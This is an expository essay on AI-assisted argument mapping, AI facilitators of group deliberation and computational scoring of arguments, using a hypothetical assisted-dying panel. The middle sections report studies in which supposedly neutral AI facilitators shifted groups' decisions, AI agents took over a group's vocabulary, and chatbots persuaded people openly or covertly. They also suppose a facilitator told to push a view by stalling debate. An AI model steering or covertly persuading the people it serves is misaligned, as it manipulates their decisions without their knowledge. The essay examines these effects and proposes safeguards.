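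Implied premises raise a similar problem, because a premise can make sense in an argument without being what the speaker had in mind. Pirozelli and colleagues had their system fill in what the textbook arguments left unsaid. One argument was that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college does not want to lose tuition fees. The system added that the teacher must follow the board's orders, which the author almost certainly assumed. Two annotators gave the added premises an average of 2.86 out of 3, but they were rating whether the premises made sense, not whether the speaker had meant them.

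Gareth's question about responsibility shows the difference. A program that read it as an objection might add the premise "Nobody should give advice on dying unless someone can be held responsible for it". This premise completes the argument and counts against letting the system give a view. But Gareth may only think that the company should compensate families when the system does harm. A change in the law could achieve that without stopping the system from giving its view. The two premises lead the panel to different decisions, and the first would group Gareth with people he disagrees with.

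Pirozelli and colleagues note that speakers also sometimes leave out a premise on purpose, to avoid exposing it to scrutiny. A tool that supplies the missing premise is useful if it guesses correctly, but if it guesses wrong, the speaker has to publicly disown a view they never expressed.

Singh's thesis tested whether models can find values in a discussion. Two people read five British parliamentary debates and separately listed the values, conflicts between values and points of agreement. Together they found 52 items, but only 18 were on both lists. Singh then compared a small open model's answers with a list the two had agreed on. In the first round of adjusting the instructions, 74% of the values the model proposed were on the agreed list, but it found only 31% of the values on that list. Only 11% of the conflicts it proposed were on the list. It often mistook one speaker's weighing of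 two options for a conflict between values, and some of the values it named had no basis in the debate.

The model was far weaker than today's best, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a current system could do. The human result is less likely to become outdated. If two careful readers share only about a third of their findings, a higher score means that a program agrees more closely with one reader's interpretation, which the speaker might reject too.

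Human mappers also misattribute values, as the facilitator nearly did with Piotr's worry about people who feel they are a burden, but a program can more easily repeat its work. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system's maps varied considerably between runs, and they suggest producing several and choosing the most coherent. In a dispute over values, it may be better to treat the variation as a warning that the program may have misattributed a value. If five runs supply three different premises for Gareth's argument, the program should show him all three and let him say which, if any, he meant.

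### What automation saves and what checking adds

To consult 5,000 residents, a city would need 400 or more facilitated sessions. At 90 minutes each, these would take at least 600 hours of a skilled mapper's time. A language model could produce a rough map of 5,000 written comments in an afternoon. Automation removes most of the work of drawing the map, and many consultations would otherwise have no map.

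Checking the entries uses up some of the time saved. If each comment contained three points, there would be 15,000 entries, and spending 30 seconds on each would take a person 125 hours, or about three working weeks. That is still far less than 600 hours, but 30 seconds is only enough to compare a label with the original comment. To check a link, the reader also has to know what else is on the map. Finding every duplicate the program had missed would mean comparing about 112 million pairs of entries, which nobody could do by hand.

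Checking a random sample of 400 entries would take less work and would estimate the overall error rate to within about five percentage points, enough to tell a usable map from a bad one. It would not correct errors outside the sample, and it would do little to protect unusual views. If only ten of the 15,000 entries raised a particular objection, the sample would miss all ten about three times in four.

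The organisers could instead ask all contributors to check their own points. This would take each person a minute or two, and only they know what they meant. But some will not reply, and those who do may not be typical. Contributors also cannot judge whether their comment belongs in the same box as others without seeing those comments, so the program would have to show them the others and ask whether they make the same point.

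Checking also takes skill, so automation reduces the hours of skilled work more than the need for skill. Someone who cannot tell a duty not to deceive from a right to a straight answer will approve a box that combines them. The program's fluent labels may make such mistakes more likely. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey of knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking.

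Using a program to draft the map most easily saves time in a small meeting, where speakers are present to check how their points are recorded. While twelve people talk, the program can draft each entry, and a facilitator can correct it and confirm it with the speaker before moving on. The facilitator types less and can focus more on the discussion. With thousands of written comments, the organisers have to choose what to check. In a dispute over values, they should start with the entries where the program merged points or supplied a premise, since those are the most likely to attribute to people a principle they do not hold.

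## How AI facilitators intervene, and how they can steer a group

A program that maps a discussion can also help to run it. If nobody has objected to a position, the program can prompt the group for objections. This gives a group without a trained mapper a kind of facilitator as well as a record. But the prompt changes what the group discusses next, which may change what the group decides.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process interventions from content interventions. Process interventions include keeping time, inviting quiet members to speak and summing up. Content interventions include recommending an option or bringing in new information. Designers of AI facilitators mostly try to limit them to process, but process interventions can still steer a group, meaning they can change what it decides in a way it did not ask for. For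 example, a chair who always lets the same person speak last may affect the vote without giving an opinion.

### A facilitator that reads the map

D-Agree, a discussion platform developed in Japan by Takayuki Ito and colleagues, has an AI facilitator that works from an issue map. The platform uses four elements based on IBIS: issues, ideas (IBIS positions), pros and cons. As people post, the software classifies each sentence and adds it to a tree.

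Suppose the assisted dying panel meets on a platform of this kind, and Hannah has just proposed that the system should decline to give a view. The facilitator then goes through a loop:

1. **Read the map.** There are three positions. "Give a view" and "Lay out the main views" each have one argument for and one against. "Decline" has only an argument for it.
2. **Find a gap.** The program has rules about what a complete map contains, such as an objection to every position and a position under every issue. "Decline" has no objection.
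3. **Choose a prompt.** The program fills in a template or has a language model write a question, such as "What might a patient lose if the system declined to answer?"
4. **Post it.** The question appears in the group's chat.
5. **Update the map.** Ruth replies that the patient would have less to go on. The program adds her reply as an objection to "Decline" and reads the map again.

If the program mapped Ruth's reply under the wrong position, "Decline" would still seem to have no objection, and the program would ask the group for one again. Even when the map is correct, the rule can mislead, since a position may have no objections because nobody has thought of one or because everyone agrees with it.

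Hadfi, Haqbeen, Sahab and Ito described two trials of such an agent in *Argumentative Conversational Agents for Online Discussions* (2021). In the larger one, more than 1,000 Afghan citizens discussed urban policy in Kabul. The agent made participants more responsive and increased the number of issues and ideas. In the smaller one, 16 students debated globalisation and taxation in Myanmar, and the agent polarised the debate by reinforcing their existing positions. Sixteen students are too few to support a general conclusion, but the two results are compatible, because an agent that asks people for more reasons will get them, and people find it easiest to think of reasons for what they already believe.

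Bhatia and colleagues summarise two studies. Ito and colleagues built a chat agent that keeps an IBIS tree of the conversation and posts facilitation messages, and reported more comprehensive discussions and more satisfied users. Nomura and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with several IBIS-based AI agents each produced more ideas and felt less hesitant to contribute than people who brainstormed only with other people. Less hesitation would be valuable in a discussion about dying. But brainstorming aims to produce many ideas, and neither result shows whether the agents influenced which ideas people preferred.

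### When the task has a right answer

Several recent experiments have measured how AI facilitators affect decisions. These facilitators read the chat rather than a map, but their loop is similar. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), the program checks for new messages every ten seconds. When it finds one, a language model scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message that presents an alternative. If the top score is above 70, the model writes the highest-scoring message. The program discards it if somebody has posted in the meantime, because it may no longer fit.

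Córdova and colleagues tested the program on 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts about the candidates that the others did not, and the group could be sure of the best candidate only by pooling them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. When the facilitator posted to the whole group, 26 of 46 (57%) did, and the result was the same when it advised each member privately. The facilitator did not know which candidate was best.

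Alsobay and colleagues had less success with a similar task, in which 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. In some groups, an AI facilitator posted every 90 seconds. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator, and were more likely to hear something new from every member (61% against 39%). But only 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unfacilitated groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

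The facilitated groups often had the facts they needed. If they had added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. A map that listed each fact under the city it described might have helped them do this, but the experiment did not include one.

Two differences may explain why Córdova's facilitator did better. It chose when to intervene and presented alternatives, while the other facilitator posted on a timer. Its groups also had an easier task, because their members started out favouring different candidates, whereas in the city task everyone's information pointed to the same wrong city.

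The better result is also harder to apply to values. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate. They also exchanged nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement, so some of the improvement may have come from winning over the last dissenter. That helps when the dissenter is wrong about a job candidate, but on the assisted dying panel it might lead Hannah to drop an objection she still holds, and there would be no correct answer to check the result against. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their method helps in such cases.

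### Reflection before the discussion

An AI system can also question people before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought about a policy, which of their beliefs they knew to be true and which they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. All the participants then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three. The topics were federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and police use of live facial recognition.

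The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates each message on criteria such as how well it justifies a claim and whether it treats counterarguments with respect. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. Writing alone did not improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

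In groups whose members disagreed, the chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.38 standard deviations, while groups with no opposing views gained nothing. This is encouraging for disputes over values, but attempts to build consensus raise scores on the index, and consensus is not always what a divided group needs. The same language model also ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards a style the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared the scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely to explain the whole effect.

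Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the chatbot steered people's opinions. Overall, opinions moved in the same direction and by about the same amount in every condition, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot mainly affected when people changed their ratings. Of those who talked to it, 30% changed their rating before the discussion began, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The video group caught up during the discussion. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically push people towards a view, and the evidence supports that conclusion for these three policies.

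This kind of reflection would fit well with mapping. Gareth, who complained that a chatbot had not given his mother "a straight answer", could have worked out what he meant before a program labelled it. Guided Sensemaking has a questioning agent for this purpose, and Li's experiment makes the idea more plausible.

### The charity study

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that a supposedly neutral facilitator can steer a group. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, ran two experiments in which 879 participants decided how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities.

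Participants worked in groups of three for three rounds. In each round they privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations. The first experiment (204 people) compared three AI models. The second (675 people) compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator. The "summarisation" facilitator recapped what people had said. The "principles" facilitator checked for six problems, such as one person dominating or a group agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in when it found one.

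The main measure was the increase in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the principles facilitator. Neither facilitator made a significant difference, perhaps because half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement, which left little room for improvement.

But facilitation did change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget in discussions with the principles facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser, than in discussions without a facilitator. Three charities shared each budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of the average share of 33.3%. The researchers had instructed both facilitators to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

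Parisi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the transcripts and found that the facilitators often restated a split that one participant had suggested. Repeating an unusual proposal may make it seem more legitimate, or give everyone a number to start from. If so, a facilitator can steer a group by summarising its discussion, even without a bias towards any charity.

The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory because they designed the study to measure agreement. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 comparisons, of which about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for the 18 comparisons, so it is probably real. Its size is less certain, because the largest of many estimates tends to be too large. The explanation is less certain still, because the researchers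 did not test a facilitator that summarised without repeating anyone's numbers.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive, but the measurements did not support this. With a facilitator, the three members of each group contributed messages as unevenly as they did without one, and each group sent about 14 messages per round instead of 15. Participants rated how far they felt heard at an average of 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one. A survey of whether people liked the facilitator would have given favorable results but would not have shown the change in the donations.

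The study is limited as evidence about mapping because five minutes is very short, the participants had little reason to disagree strongly, and no group used a map. A map might reduce this kind of steering, because a proposal gets one box however often people mention it. It might also increase it, because the box stays visible for the whole meeting while a chat message scrolls away. An experiment could test which effect is larger by giving half of the groups a map.

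### When AI agents supply the words

A mapping facilitator also chooses words. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents that take part as ordinary members affect a group's vocabulary. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired participants at random, and each described the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Over time, groups settled on a shared way of describing the shape.

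The effect depended on how many participants were AI agents. When one in eight participants was an agent, agreement was 8% stronger than in all-human groups, and the agents mostly adapted to the humans. When a third were agents, agreement was 23% weaker. When three-quarters were, agreement was strong again, but it formed around the agents' vocabulary. Groups with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with many used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Even when agents made up only a third of a group, they contributed 61% of the words in its final descriptions.

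One reason is that the agents all ran on the same language model and so began with similar descriptions, while the humans began with different ones. The agents also changed their wording less than the humans did. People were reluctant to adopt a description they thought came from an AI system, but many did as it became common in the group.

The comparison is useful even though describing a shape is very different from discussing how people should die, and these agents were participants, not facilitators. In a meeting of twelve people with one AI facilitator, the facilitator is one voice in thirteen, which resembles the condition where humans led. But if it writes every label, it supplies all the words on the map. If it always shortened "I don't want a machine telling my mother what it thinks" to "autonomy concern", the group might start to discuss autonomy, although the speaker was talking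 about his mother.

### Deliberate persuasion

None of these facilitators was trying to change anyone's mind, but an organiser could instruct one to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems' advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and message length, trained experts could match them.

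Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Models told to argue for a side changed people's views, while ordinary informative conversations had no detectable effect.

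This suggests that an AI facilitator's own political leanings will not do much to convert the people it talks to. It is less reassuring about a facilitator that has been told to push a view. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas a facilitator is on the subject from the first minute and speaks to everyone who will vote. It could also change the vote without changing anyone's mind about what matters, by keeping the panel busy with objections to "Decline" until time runs out, so that the other two positions escape scrutiny.

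Telling people that the facilitator is an AI system may not protect them from being steered. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Labelling a public policy message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, although most participants believed the label.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people who thought they were talking to an AI system argued back less, and were persuaded more, than people who thought they were talking to a person. All the participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with a language model, but the researchers told some of them otherwise. Those who thought it was an AI system saw little point in arguing with something that couldn't change its mind.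 People have a right to know what they are talking to, but organisers should not count disclosure as a defence against steering.

### Where a mapping facilitator can steer

Even a facilitator that never argues has several opportunities to influence the result. The table applies them to the assisted dying panel.

| What the facilitator controls | How it could steer the panel | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
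| Root question | "Should the system give its own view?" leaves out whether it should discuss the subject at all. | Let participants challenge the question, and keep their alternatives on the map. |
| Wording | "Refuse to answer" sounds worse than "Decline". | Use the speaker's words, link to the original, and ask the speaker to confirm. |
| Order | The position at the top of the map, or the one just summarised, gets more attention. | Vary the order, and mention every position in each summary. |
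| Which gaps get prompts | The program asks for objections to "Decline" but not to "Give a view". | Publish the rule, post prompts where everyone can see them, and keep a log. |

The safeguard for the root question has no experimental support, because in all of the experiments on facilitation and reflection the researchers chose the question and participants had to answer it. The case for letting people challenge the question rests instead on the nature of wicked problems. IBIS allows such a challenge, but an AI facilitator needs an instruction to treat "That's the wrong question" as a contribution. If it treated the remark as a digression, it would guide Hannah back to the question she was rejecting. The principles facilitator in the charity study had instructions to bring groups back when they drifted off topic, which is sensible when the task is to divide a budget but risky when the topic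 itself is in dispute.

In one version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues told the agents to adopt more of their partners' expressions. The agents' influence on the concepts people used, relative to their influence on vocabulary, fell by 43%, and the group's agreement did not weaken significantly. When the researchers told the agents to stick to their own expressions, that relative influence more than doubled and agreement fell by about 10%. A facilitator that uses people's own words may therefore shape their thinking less without making it harder for them to understand one another. Guided Sensemaking's links to the original posts serve a similar purpose, but nobody has tested whether they help.

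Tomaino's finding suggests that asking speakers to confirm a label, as in dialogue mapping, may work less well when a program does the asking. If people argue less with an AI system because they think it can't be persuaded, they may also be less likely to tell it that a label is wrong. His participants were defending opinions rather than correcting summaries, so the finding may not apply to labels. A program could make correction easier by offering two different labels and asking which is closer, so that speakers don't have to reject the only one.

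The charity study gives reason to worry about the order in which positions are presented, but it offers no tested remedy. If repetition gave unusual proposals more weight, a facilitator should avoid repeating one proposal more than others. Organisers who run many sessions can also randomise the order. Order would still have an effect within each session, but over many sessions it would favour no position, and organisers could measure the size of the effect by comparing sessions.

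The last row is the most specific to mapping, because a program that looks for gaps determines which parts of the map grow. A rule such as "ask for an objection to any position that has none" can be unfair to positions raised late. On the panel it applied only to Hannah's position, because she spoke last and nobody had had time to reply. Waiting until every position had been open for the same length of time would be fairer. The rule also ignores how strong the objections are, so after one weak objection to "Give a view", the program would stop asking for more.

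Posting prompts publicly has better support than sending them privately. Córdova and colleagues found that groups with a shared facilitator chose the right candidate as often as groups whose members each had a private one, and participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member was told something different. In a dispute over values, public prompts also let the rest of the group notice a slanted question and object to it. However, a public nudge may embarrass a quiet person, and Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better.

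The principles facilitator in the charity study logged a reason for every intervention, which makes it possible to check whether it followed its rule. The log shows that it nearly always responded to each problem as its designers intended, for example by inviting quiet members to speak when participation was uneven. Yet it was associated with the largest shift in donations of any facilitator in the study. A program can follow a neutral rule and still change the result, so inspecting the rule and the log is not enough to establish that it didn't steer the group.

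Organisers therefore need to compare decisions as well. Parisi and colleagues noticed the shift only because they could compare their results with discussions that had no facilitator. A city planning 400 sessions could run 100 of them, chosen at random, without the AI facilitator or with a different one. If the two groups reached different conclusions, the city would know, before acting on the result, that the facilitator had affected it. A company with a single panel of twelve can't make that comparison, but it can ask members for their private views before and after the discussion, and ask those who changed their minds what persuaded them. People do not always know, though, and someone who moved towards a number that the facilitator repeated may honestly credit a colleague's argument.

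### Comparison with human facilitators

Human facilitators can steer groups too, as the developers of dialogue mapping acknowledge, so it would be unfair to reject AI facilitators for having an influence that people accept from a consultant. AI facilitators should be judged by whether they steer groups more than human facilitators do, or in ways that are harder to notice and correct.

There is little direct evidence comparing AI facilitators with human ones. The charity study and the experiment by Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, groups with a human facilitator chose the best city 30% of the time, compared with 23% for groups with the AI facilitator, which is not a significant difference. The humans sent about nine messages of nine words each, while the AI facilitator sent seven messages of 79 words. It addressed a particular member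 in 68% of its messages, and the humans did so in 25%. But the human facilitators were ordinary participants who had read brief instructions. A professional, who typically charges between $1,500 and $3,000 a day in the United States according to the same researchers, might have done better. The city task also had a right answer, so the experiment could test whether a facilitator helped, but not whether one favoured a particular set of values.

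An AI facilitator is easier to test for bias than a human one. Before a meeting, organisers can run it on the same practice discussions with the positions reordered, or with the arguments for and against swapped, and see whether its prompts change. They can repeat this many times and replace the program if it fails. They can't test a human facilitator this way, because a person would soon recognise the exercise. But an AI facilitator that treats positions evenly in these tests may still influence a real group, because part of its effect depends on how people respond.

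Human and AI facilitators differ most when one program runs many meetings. Suppose a city hires 400 human facilitators, and each shifts a budget by about 5.5 percentage points, independently and with equal chances of up or down. Most of the shifts cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 0.3 points in the city's overall average (5.5 divided by the square root of 400). If a single AI facilitator runs all 400 meetings and shifts each budget by 5.5 points in the same direction, the average is off by 5.5 points. Real human facilitators are not fully independent, since they may share a training course, a social class or an employer with a preferred outcome. Using several AI models would also restore some variety, provided they do not all lean the same way, which the city would have to test.

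## How arguments in a map are weighed by calculation

A finished map shows which reasons bear on which positions, but not which position has the best case. On the assisted dying panel's map, each of the three positions has one argument for it and one against, so counting arguments gives a three-way tie. Computer scientists have devised other rules for calculating a result. Some identify which arguments a person can accept together, and others give every position a score. Somebody has to say how much each value or argument counts before the rules can produce a single answer to a dispute over values.

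### Which arguments can stand together

Most of this work starts from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which reduces a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The calculation does not use the content of the arguments.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if none of its members attacks another. It is *admissible* if it also defends itself, meaning that its members attack every argument that attacks any of them. A *preferred* set is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains, and a dispute can have several. Dung also defined a more cautious *grounded* set. It contains the arguments that nothing attacks, any arguments these defend, any that the enlarged set defends, and so on until there is nothing left to add.

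The framework has no supporting links, so each argument has to combine one of the panel's positions with its reason, as in "Give a view, because hiding one would be dishonest." The system can do only one of the three things, so each argument attacks the other two. This produces three preferred sets, each containing one argument, and an empty grounded set. The panel could consistently adopt any one of the three positions, but it doesn't have to adopt a particular one.

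Adding the map's three objections changes this. Each objection attacks a position, and nothing attacks the objections because nobody has answered them. The only preferred set now contains the three objections and no positions. Dung sums up his principle with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", and the objections are the last word on this map. Rejecting every position would be reasonable if the objections were conclusive, but Ruth can accept that millions of people would get the same nudge and still think that honesty matters more.

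### When an attack fails

In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon labels each argument with the value it promotes and treats an audience as a ranking of those values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's.

The panel's arguments might carry these labels:

- **Honesty:** "Give a view, because hiding one would be dishonest."
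- **Patient's choice:** "Lay out the main views, because the choice belongs to the patient", and the objection to declining, "The patient has less to go on."
- **Avoiding influence:** "Decline, because a system that declines nudges nobody", and the objections that millions would get the same nudge and that choosing which views to include also nudges people.

For an audience that puts honesty first, every attack on "Give a view" fails and that position's attacks on the others succeed, so the system should give a view. An audience that puts the patient's choice first concludes from the same map that the system should lay out the main views.

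On a map this simple, the calculation only reports which value came top. It does more work once the panel answers Piotr's question about whether the system has any views to hide. Bench-Capon treats a factual argument as free of values, so it can defeat any argument it attacks. If the panel agrees that the system has no views, Ruth's argument fails for every audience:

| Values, most important first | Result | Result if the system has no views |
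|---|---|---|
| Honesty, patient's choice, avoiding influence | Give a view | Lay out the main views |
| Honesty, avoiding influence, patient's choice | Give a view | Decline |
| Patient's choice, then the others in either order | Lay out the main views | Lay out the main views |
| Avoiding influence, then the others in either order | Decline | Decline |

Two people who both put honesty first, and who had agreed until now, part company over their second value.

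In Bench-Capon's example, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, while she is out, and uses some of hers. Whichever of life and property people rank higher, they conclude that he may take the insulin only if he replaces it. Carla may need the insulin to live, so even for people who put life first, the danger to her defeats the claim that Hal may do anything to save himself. Her right to compensation defeats that claim for people who put property first. Bench-Capon calls an argument that survives every ranking *objectively acceptable*.

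"Objectively" is a strong word here, because the result depends on which arguments are on the map. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, the argument about her life disappears and the result again depends on the ranking.

The result depends on the labels as much as on the arguments. Suppose the mapper had labelled Ruth's argument "patient's choice", because patients choose better when they get a straight answer. An audience that ranked the patient's choice first would then have no way to decide between giving a view and laying out the main views. Labelling a claim as a fact has an even larger effect. Whether an AI system has views depends partly on what counts as a view, and a mapper who entered Piotr's doubt as an established fact would defeat Ruth's argument before anyone had discussed what counts as one.

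It is also unclear how closely people's reasoning matches these methods. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019) compares six rules in Dung's tradition, none of which accounts for values, with people's judgements of arguments in ordinary language. The cautious grounded rule was one of the two that best predicted those judgements.

### Scores instead of rankings

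Under a ranking of values, no number of arguments from a lower value can defeat one argument from a higher value. Many people don't think like this. They might rank honesty first and still decide against it if there are enough arguments on the other side.

In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, the effects of several arguments can add up. "Bipolar" means that arguments can support as well as attack each other. Each argument has a *base score* between 0 and 1, which is its strength before counting the arguments for and against it. A rule then calculates its final strength.

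*Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) presents DF-QuAD, a widely used rule designed for IBIS maps. "Discontinuity-free" refers to a fault in an earlier rule, under which a weak objection could sharply lower a score. In one example, designers were choosing whether the building's management system or the occupants should control a room's ventilation. Control by the occupants scored 0.95 under the earlier rule, but one weak objection, that careless users can cause losses, cut this to 0.675. Under DF-QuAD it fell only to 0.85.

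DF-QuAD has three steps:

1. **Combine the supporters.** If their strengths are v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, the combined support is s = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ). With no supporters, s = 0.
2. **Combine the attackers** in the same way, to get a.
3. **Adjust the base score, b.** If s is at least as large as a, the final strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a). If a is larger, it is b − b(a − s).

On a map with several layers, the program starts with the outermost arguments, so an objection to an objection weakens its target before that target affects the position.

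Suppose "Give a view" has a neutral base score of 0.5. The honesty argument supports it with a strength of 0.6, and Ruth's point that some patients find another person's view helpful supports it with a strength of 0.5. The objection that millions would get the same nudge has a strength of 0.6.

- Combined support: 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8
- Combined attack: 0.6
- Final strength: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6

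Now Piotr adds his other objection, that people who feel they are a burden may be swayed, and the panel scores it at 0.9.

- Combined attack: 1 − (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.96
- Final strength: 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.8) = 0.42

If the panel accepts positions that score above 0.5, the new objection has reversed the decision.

A program can also repeat the calculation without a given argument to show how much the result depends on it. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for discussions between language models. On the panel's map, removing the objection about millions of people would raise the score only from 0.42 to 0.45. Removing the one about people who feel they are a burden would restore it to 0.6, so the panel should focus on that objection.

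Duplicate arguments distort the scores. In the first calculation, entering the objection about millions of people twice, in different words, would raise the combined attack from 0.6 to 0.84 and lower the final strength from 0.6 to 0.48, which would reverse the decision. Jin and colleagues therefore discard arguments whose wording is too close to something already on the map. But a filter like this might delete Gareth's point about a straight answer as a copy of Ruth's point about honesty.

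### OmouAI

The calculation needs base scores, which a language model often supplies in recent systems. In OmouAI, a person discusses a policy with simulated characters, and DF-QuAD or a similar rule calculates the result. *OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design but no trial with users.

The user enters a claim, such as "An AI system should give its own view on assisted dying", and chooses the characters, called personas. Each persona has three to five value commitments, a description of the evidence it accepts, and a setting for how cautiously it reasons from that evidence. A persona can be a stakeholder, a domain expert who argues only from evidence, or a devil's advocate who only attacks. The user also selects goals, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and the program calculates a result for the claim and for each goal.

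A language model writes arguments on behalf of the personas and classifies each one as empirical, predictive or normative (roughly, a fact, a prediction or a value). It sets the base score of an empirical or predictive argument by how much evidence the persona finds for it, and that of a normative argument by how strongly the persona's commitments support it. The claim itself starts at 0.5.

The user types ordinary messages. When a message contains an argument, the model restates it and proposes a link to something on the map. The user confirms or redirects the link before the argument is added, and states their confidence on a five-level scale, which becomes the argument's base score.

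Confirming each link protects users from some of the mistakes that automated mapping makes. Classifying the arguments also improves on ordinary IBIS, which gives them all the same type. The scoring is harder to defend. A persona whose values produced a normative argument will usually endorse it, so most such arguments will presumably score well, and the result will depend heavily on which personas the user picks. Suppose a hospice chaplain and a disability campaigner each make one argument against the claim, a patients' advocate makes one for it, and all three arguments score 0.8. The claim's final score is 0.42. With two personas for the claim and one against, it would be 0.58.

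Predictive arguments have a different problem, which is that strong evidence can give a trivial objection too much weight. For example, there may be overwhelming evidence that answers containing a view are longer. If the model scored that objection by its evidence alone, it would count almost as heavily as a conclusive moral objection, although hardly anyone would care about the extra length. A user could weaken the objection by replying that a few extra sentences do no harm, but someone has to notice that the reply is missing from the map.

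*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which describes software for managing company data, suggests using a separate model to score arguments, so that no program assesses its own. This would remove a conflict of interest, but to score a normative argument, the separate model would need values to judge by, and the panel would have to choose them.

### What people can contest

Supporters of these systems argue that calculation makes a decision contestable, because people can see which argument led to the result and challenge it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) define contestability formally in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. Adding an argument for a claim, or raising the base score of an existing one, must never lower the claim's final strength, and doing either with an argument against the claim must never increase it.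 The researchers prove that DF-QuAD meets these conditions.

In one example, a program wrongly classified a claim as false. A user spotted a fallacy in the main objection and lowered the objection's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. This is an advantage over a chatbot that gives only a verdict, since arguing with the chatbot may change its answer for no clear reason or not at all.

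Under DF-QuAD, a user's intervention may leave the verdict unchanged, although Vasileiou and colleagues say that an intervention always moves the verdict in the intended direction. Rago, Čyras and Toni point out in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that a single attacker with a strength of 1 brings the combined attack to its maximum, so further attackers make no difference.

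Hannah believes that no machine should ever advise anyone about ending a life. If the panel scores her objection at 1, "Give a view" can never rise above its base score of 0.5, because the combined support for it cannot exceed 1. This gives Hannah a veto. If the panel scores her objection at 0.95, two supporting arguments at 0.8 each would outweigh it. The panel still has to decide whether her conviction is a fixed limit, and the calculation only turns that decision into a choice between two nearly identical scores.

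The other base scores contain value judgements too. Suppose Ruth thinks 0.9 is too high for the objection about people who feel they are a burden, and proposes 0.4. The final strength of "Give a view" would then be 0.52 instead of 0.42, and the panel would accept that option. Ruth and Piotr can both check the arithmetic and find no mistake. They might still disagree about how many people would be swayed or about how much those people should count, and a single number doesn't show which.

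Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that scoring an argument is "quite subjective" and expect people's scores to vary widely. They avoided this problem by testing their system on claims already known to be true or false, where it was about as accurate as asking the same language models directly. The panel has no such answers to test its scores against. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies similar methods to online debates, calls setting initial strengths in real discussions "critical yet underexplored".

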